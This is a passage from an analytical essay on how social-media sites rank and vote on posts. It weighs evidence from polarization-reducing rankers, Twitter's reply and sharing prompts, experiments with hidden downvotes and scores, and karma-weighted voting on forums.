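Suppose a furious but well-argued post scores 0.5 for $C$, 0.6 for $P$ and 0.4 for $T$, while a note of thanks scores 0.3, 0 and 0. Uprank Bridging puts the furious post first, by 0.5 to 0.3. With demotion, the furious post scores 0 and the note of thanks ranks first. The post about idiots would do badly under both formulas, since it contains an insult and no argument.

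Polarization fell by 0.042 standard deviations when the ranker included demotion and by 0.015 when it didn't. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the difference between the two wasn't, so the experiment suggests that demotion helps but doesn't establish it. Piccardi's experiment, which moved hostile posts down, provides some independent support. Demotion didn't make the feed less appealing either, since the ranker that included it increased time on X more than any other and had no clear effect on reported experience.

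Add News reduced polarization just as much without demoting anything, but people reported a worse experience. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the project's summary, suggests this was because the team did too little testing with users, or because news about the other party is "kind of a downer". Stray and colleagues also wonder whether new posts displaced ones that people valued. That explanation fits Challenging Stereotypes, which removed posts, better than Add News, which only pushed them further down.

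Diverse Approval had the smallest effect on polarization and cut time on X by about 17 per cent. These results are weak evidence against bridging-based ranking because the researchers never systematically checked the model's guesses about Republicans and Democrats.

### Whether small gains justify a new ranking

If attitudes follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.027 standard deviations moves a typical person from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 49th. The project's summary contrasts this with one-off treatments, such as watching an advertisement or taking a quiz, which produce a 5.4-point change on the 100-point scale but wear off, whereas a site can keep a new ranking permanently. The summary also predicts a larger effect if everybody's feed changed, partly because people who post would adapt to the new rules. How they would adapt is hard to predict, since some might learn to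 write more constructively and others might only learn which phrases a classifier scores highly. For example, a politician who opens an attack with a touching personal story would gain from one of the six constructive scores.

The extension ran only on desktop computers, which probably hid some of the effect. Just over half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of only about eight and a half active minutes a day on the three sites. Much of the rest was presumably on phones or other platforms, where the researchers changed nothing. The participants were also willing to let researchers alter their feeds for months, and 62 per cent leaned Democratic, so other users might respond differently.

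Lost engagement is a more serious objection than the title of the project's summary implies. The reported loss on Facebook was about a third of a minute a day, but participants averaged only about five and a half recorded minutes there, so they lost nearly 7 per cent of their time on the site. Few companies would accept that willingly. On X the reported gain was about 11 per cent, which makes it hard to argue that X's own ranking was already the best for keeping people on the site. Nobody knows why the platforms differed.

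Someone also has to decide what counts as constructive. For the two Jigsaw rankers, the people who labelled about 12,000 comments and the researchers who chose the weights decided. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly detected long comments, and another for profanity because it too often marked down constructive posts. The penalty for moral outrage is a harder problem, because an accurate, angry report of police brutality would lose points for its anger.

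The alternatives give this decision to someone else. Hacker News leaves it partly to moderators, and value-based ranking leaves it to each reader, who may choose to hear only from allies. Community Notes leaves it to contributors who disagree, but its software determines which disagreement counts. The 2022 version measured disagreement along a single spectrum, the one that best explained past ratings, so a note could win approval from both ends and still divide people by age or religion.

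Some of the project's members are now building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools that will let Bluesky users pick or design feeds of this kind. They could then reject a definition of "constructive" they dislike. But the people who choose a calmer feed may already be the least hostile.

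## Slowing reactions and weighting voters

A site can also keep its ranking formula and change the reactions that go into it. Some sites make people pause before they post or share, some change which votes people can cast or see, and others give trusted members more say.

### A pause before an offensive reply

In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested the effect of adding friction to offensive replies on Twitter. When a user pressed "Reply" to post a message that a classifier judged offensive, a prompt asked whether they wanted to review it first. They could post it unchanged, edit it or delete it. Over six weeks in early 2021, the researchers randomly assigned 219,052 users who had written such replies to see the prompts at most twice a day or not at all.

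The prompted users sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4 per cent fewer than the control group's 6.20. The prompts had no detectable effect on their total number of replies.

Most prompts had no immediate effect. Users posted 69 per cent of the replies as written, cancelled 9 per cent and revised 22 per cent. The researchers compared 100 of the revised replies with the originals and found 37 less offensive, three more offensive and 60 about the same. In 18 cases the writer had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. This could exaggerate the measured fall in offensive replies, because the researchers counted them with the same classifier that triggered the prompts. If the classifier missed all the disguised words, they would account for about a fifth of the fall.

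Some of the improvement came later, as 12.9 per cent fewer people in the prompted group went on to write at least five replies that qualified for a prompt. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that about 70 per cent of the reduction in offensive replies came from people cancelling or cleaning up replies, and the rest from people writing fewer offensive ones. The prompts apparently covered only about a third of offensive replies, perhaps because of the daily limit, so prompting more of them might have had a larger effect.

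The prompts' effect might also have worn off faster. Users cancelled 11 per cent of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one, and a six-week test can't show whether they would still pay attention after a year. Frequent offenders responded to their first prompt much as occasional ones did. All three researchers worked at Twitter, which funded the study.

Katsaros and colleagues designed the prompt for people in a "hot state" who would later regret what they wrote. Prompted users later deleted as many tweets as the control group, which suggests that the prompt did not spare them regret. It had a small effect on other people, however. Among replies to the tweets in question from users outside the experiment, 2.9 per cent were offensive in the prompted group and 3.1 per cent in the control group.

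### Prompts before sharing

In June 2020 Twitter began testing a prompt on Android phones that asked people to open an article before retweeting it. According to company figures in Neowin's *Twitter's experiment to get more people to read articles before tweeting worked* (2020), people opened articles 40 per cent more often after seeing the prompt. The number of people opening an article before retweeting it rose by 33 per cent, and some people decided not to retweet after opening the article.

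These percentages are relative to an unstated starting point. If 30 people in 100 had been opening articles before retweeting them, a 33 per cent increase would bring the number to about 40. TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* reports that Twitter concluded more people were reading, but someone may open an article just to satisfy the prompt.

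Around the 2020 American election, Twitter also warned people who tried to share posts it had labelled as misleading. It credited this warning with a 29 per cent fall in quote tweets of those posts, according to MPR News' *Twitter keeps some measures it says slowed election misinformation* (2020). (A quote tweet shares a post with the user's own comment attached.)

A broader change from the same period encouraged people to write a quote tweet whenever they tried to retweet anything. Twitter's *2020 election update* (2020) reported 23 per cent fewer retweets, 26 per cent more quote tweets and 20 per cent less sharing overall. These figures imply that quote tweets had made up about 6 per cent of sharing. For every 1,000 shares before the change, there were about 216 fewer retweets and only 16 more quote tweets after it.

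The extra comments weren't very thoughtful either. Twitter reported that 45 per cent of quote tweets included single-word affirmations and 70 per cent had fewer than 25 characters (Nieman Lab, 2020). It withdrew the prompt on 16 December 2020. The prompt had slowed sharing without producing the commentary the company wanted. Independent researchers who treated the change as a natural experiment found that people used quote tweets more but, on average, deliberated less when they shared.

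Twitter said the change had slowed misleading information by reducing sharing in general, so it probably slowed accurate information too. This matters because Facebook users who lost all reshared posts from their feeds ended up knowing less about the news. A warning on labelled posts avoids most of this harm but depends on the labels being right. Apart from the independent research on quote tweets, the evidence for these sharing prompts comes from company figures, which are hard to assess without the details of the comparison, particularly during an election.

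### Removing the downvote button

Removing downvotes is a more permanent change, which *Downvotes & Dislikes Considered Harmful* (2021) argues for. Its author helped create Memegen, a site where Google employees share jokes, and calls adding downvotes to it "my single greatest mistake".

The essay says that a downvote can mean that a post breaks the law, repeats another post, is off topic or merely annoys someone, and that a site should handle these cases separately. Moderators can remove illegal posts, software can point out duplicates, and readers can ignore what they dislike. It adds that small groups use downvotes to bury posts by people they want to drive out, and that newcomers whose first post does badly may never return. (Studies of downvoted authors who stayed have found them posting more, but those studies could easily miss newcomers who left.)

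The author also claims that downvotes count for more than upvotes "no matter how you do the math". Each downvote cancels one upvote in the vote score, so the claim is false there, but it holds for the Wilson bound when nearly all votes are upvotes. With $z$ at 1.96, a post with 50 upvotes and no downvotes scores 0.93. Five downvotes lower that to 0.80, and the post then needs another 105 upvotes to return to 0.93.

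But counting only upvotes makes it easier for provocative posts to win. In the earlier example, the provocative post led the thoughtful one by 6 points on vote score. Without downvotes, it would lead by 38 if the same people upvoted.

Research on sites that removed downvotes gives mixed results. In *Haters Gonna Hate?*, Khern-am-nuai, Yoo and colleagues (2020) found that posts and replies increased after one forum removed them. The replies covered a wider range of topics and their average sentiment didn't change, so people apparently didn't replace downvotes with unpleasant comments. But on the review site mentioned earlier, people wrote fewer reviews after it removed downvotes. *Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting*, an unsigned draft about Reddit, also found less commenting, with less negativity and less positivity. None of these studies was a randomised experiment, and the draft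 is weak evidence.

### Political subreddits with and without votes

Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff (2023), in *Upvotes?*, examined how people argued under different voting options. They collected 155 million comments posted in 55 political subreddits between 2010 and 2018. In nine of these subreddits, moderators had hidden one or both vote buttons at some point.

People labelled 4,500 comments for features such as facts, structured arguments, emotional language and unsupported claims, and a language model learned to label the rest. The researchers then grouped the features into three kinds of discussion. *Deliberative* comments give facts and organised reasons. *Civic* comments appeal to a group and call for specific action. *Demagogic* comments rely on emotion, unsupported claims and hostility between groups. The researchers compared each subreddit, before and after its change,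 with a similar one that had kept its buttons.

| Change | Subreddits | Deliberative and civic | Demagogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hid downvotes | 7 | More | Less |
| Later hid upvotes too | 6 | Less | More |
| Hid both at once | 2 | Less | More |

Discussion was best with upvotes alone and worst with no votes. After r/politics hid downvotes, the uncorrected share of comments with facts or structured arguments rose from 47 to 49 per cent, and the share with unsupported claims fell from 11 to 9 per cent. After r/Conservative hid upvotes as well, the uncorrected share of comments with demagogic arguments rose from 13 to 16 per cent.

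Only nine communities changed their buttons, and the same six appear in both of the first two rows, so the sample is less impressive than its 155 million comments suggest. The paper also gives two figures for unsupported claims on r/politics when both buttons were available, 11 per cent in one passage and 5.8 per cent in another. That difference is larger than the reported effect of hiding downvotes there.

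Moderators also chose when to make the change. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues argue that the moderators' reasons had little to do with how people argued. Some, for instance, were reacting to people who downvoted to express disagreement. But a community where people misuse downvotes may also be quarrelling in its comments. The researchers adjusted for written rules, such as bans on trolling, but not for how strictly moderators enforced them. They describe their findings as mainly observational.

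Hiding the downvote button didn't stop everyone from downvoting, either. Commenters in *A pilot study conducted on r/politics on Reddit*, a thread on the forum Tildes, point out that moderators had hidden the button only from people who saw the subreddit's custom design. By one commenter's count, 55 per cent of users were on mobile devices and could still downvote. According to the thread's title, the pilot found no substantial benefits. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues report that a field experiment by Matias and colleagues, apparently the same one, showed that hiding downvotes raised the proportion of commenters who hadn't previously spoken up in political subreddits. These findings are compatible, since more new voices don't necessarily make a discussion better. Because many users could still downvote, the experiment can't show what a site without downvotes would be like.

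### Hiding scores and separating agreement from quality

A site that wants to keep downvotes can hide the totals for a while, mainly to reduce herding. Tausczik and Cupani compared 34 programming and data-science subreddits that did this with 34 similar ones that didn't. The last three rows of the table are averages for posts that received at least one reply.

| | Scores visible | Scores hidden |
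|---|---|---|
| Posts that received a reply | 71% | 80% |
| Replies with links | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Poor replies | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Blocks of code in replies | 0.24 | 0.14 |

The researchers suggest that hidden scores make people less afraid to join in but also less willing to do hard work, such as writing code, because the reward is less visible. The first claim is plausible, but the second is harder to believe because half of these subreddits hid scores for an hour or less, and the votes still counted towards karma.

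The increase in poor replies may also be misleading. A reply counted as poor if moderators deleted it or its score was zero or less. Hiding scores could change how people vote, so replies of the same quality might end up with different scores. Before matching, subreddits that hid scores also had about twice as many moderators, and any difference that remained afterward could have led to more deletions. A matched comparison can't rule out these explanations.

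Members of Tildes, which has upvotes but no downvotes, tried hidden totals for just over a week. They disagreed about the results in *Comment vote counts are now visible again*. One felt less tempted to write angry rebuttals to popular comments. Another found the site lonelier, because a vote had been a quick way to show that somebody had read a comment, and now only replies showed that. This member proposed showing totals only up to 10 and shuffling the comments that reached 10. Comments with 43, 22, 14 and 11 votes would then look equally popular and appear in random order. This could help late comments, but it would discard information about which ones readers liked most.

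LessWrong gives readers two votes on each comment to avoid confusing quality with agreement. One is for overall quality and affects the comment's position and its author's karma. The other is for agreement and affects neither. Suppose 17 people with equal votes read a careful defence of an unpopular view. Fourteen vote it up for quality and three vote it down, while four agree and 13 disagree. The comment gets a quality score of 11 and an agreement score of −9. If the site had only one vote and everybody used it to express agreement, the comment would score −9 and might be hidden.

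The case for this design rests on reasoning and practitioners' experience rather than an experiment. It gives honest readers a way to express disagreement, but someone who wants to bury an opposing view can still use the quality vote, which is the only one that affects visibility. People may also sincerely think comments they disagree with are worse.

### Scarce points and earned privileges

Some sites restrict who can vote instead of changing the buttons. In the early 2000s, Slashdot typically gave each of its temporary moderators five points to use within three days, and they couldn't use points in discussions where they had commented. A moderator with five points and 300 comments to read can't react to everything, and has to decide which comments most deserve attention.

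The deadline also made moderators' power temporary, and the meta-moderators' verdicts affected who could moderate again. The high rate of approval in the site's logs shows that the system suited its users, but not that it worked better than ordinary voting would have.

Stack Overflow grants users lasting powers in stages as they earn reputation. On its traditional scale, an upvote on an answer earned the author 10 points. Users needed 15 points to upvote, 125 to downvote, 2,000 to edit other people's posts without review and 3,000 to vote to close a question. A newcomer could gain the right to upvote after receiving two upvotes on answers, but needed about 13 to gain the right to downvote. Downvoting an answer also took a point from the voter, a small deterrent. Every vote counted equally, regardless of the voter's reputation.

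Tausczik and Cupani review evidence on reputation systems. In a field experiment, adding one to the question boards of online courses brought more and faster replies. In comparisons of whole sites, programmers gave more and faster answers on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, than on email lists, but explained their reasoning more fully on the lists. These studies suggest that reputation motivates people to answer, but they don't test whether restricting votes to people with a track record improves the voting.

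### Heavier votes for experienced users

The Effective Altruism Forum lets nearly everyone vote but gives some votes more weight, a system it took from LessWrong. Users can cast an ordinary vote or a strong one, and both count for more as the user's karma rises. Henry, a member who started a debate about the system, had ordinary votes worth 2 points and strong votes worth 6, compared with 1 and 2 for someone with between 10 and 100 karma.

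One commenter in that debate showed how a few people can overrule a majority. Nine people give a comment ordinary upvotes worth 2 points each, and three give it strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7. Three quarters of the voters approve of the comment, but its score is negative.

| Rule | Upvotes | Downvotes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote counts as 1 | +9 | −3 | +6 |
| Karma-weighted votes | +18 | −24 | −6 |
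| At most a third of the votes on each side count as strong | +18 | −13 | +5 |

The last row shows the commenter's proposed remedy, which keeps the −9 downvote and counts the other two as ordinary votes worth 2. The nine people could have voted strongly too, but they couldn't have known they were in the majority. The commenter was less worried about the weights than about people choosing how often to vote strongly, because a new user who does it constantly can have more influence than a veteran who seldom does.

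Supporters of weighting say that people with a lot of karma have shown they know what a useful post looks like. The system also makes fake accounts less effective. If someone creates ten accounts with strong votes worth 2 points each, four users with Henry's voting power can outvote them, whereas with equal votes it would take 11 people. One supporter said that weighting helps keep moderation manageable and that posts with negative scores usually deserve them. Another thought it had served the forum well when membership grew rapidly in 2021 and 2022.

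Critics reply that karma measures how much a person's views and manner have pleased earlier voters, so established opinion gains the power to reward itself. Suppose a forum has 67 members in one faction and 33 in another, and everyone upvotes only their own side. If a vote's weight is proportional to the voter's karma raised to the power $a$, the larger faction's karma per member eventually exceeds the smaller one's by a factor of

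$$\left(\frac{67}{33}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

With equal votes, $a$ is zero and the factor is about 2. It rises to 2.4 when $a$ is 0.2 and 4.1 when $a$ is 0.5. If weight rises in direct proportion to karma, the factor grows without limit. The forum's entrenchment effect should be fairly mild, because its weights rise much more slowly than karma and real members vote across factions at least sometimes.

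Weighting adds a reason to downvote opponents, because lowering their karma can also reduce their voting power. One critic said this had happened to him after a dispute, when people went back and downvoted his older posts. Another member replied that the forum's rules forbid retaliatory voting, but he thought they could be enforced only against someone who did it on a large scale.

Some of the most influential accounts belong to people who strongly disagree with one another, and supporters say that unpopular but well-argued posts still do well, which is some reassurance about groupthink. But as the same critic pointed out, people who dislike the system may have left, so the opinions of those who remain probably make it look better than it is.

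All of this comes from practitioners' experience. Reddit has a forum for effective altruists where every vote has the same weight, and one member found the discussion there worse but couldn't tell whether the cause was equal voting or having fewer committed members. The staff of the forum that weights votes could test the weights more directly by recalculating old scores with equal votes, finding the posts whose ranks change most, and asking readers who can't see either score which of those posts they would rather have read.
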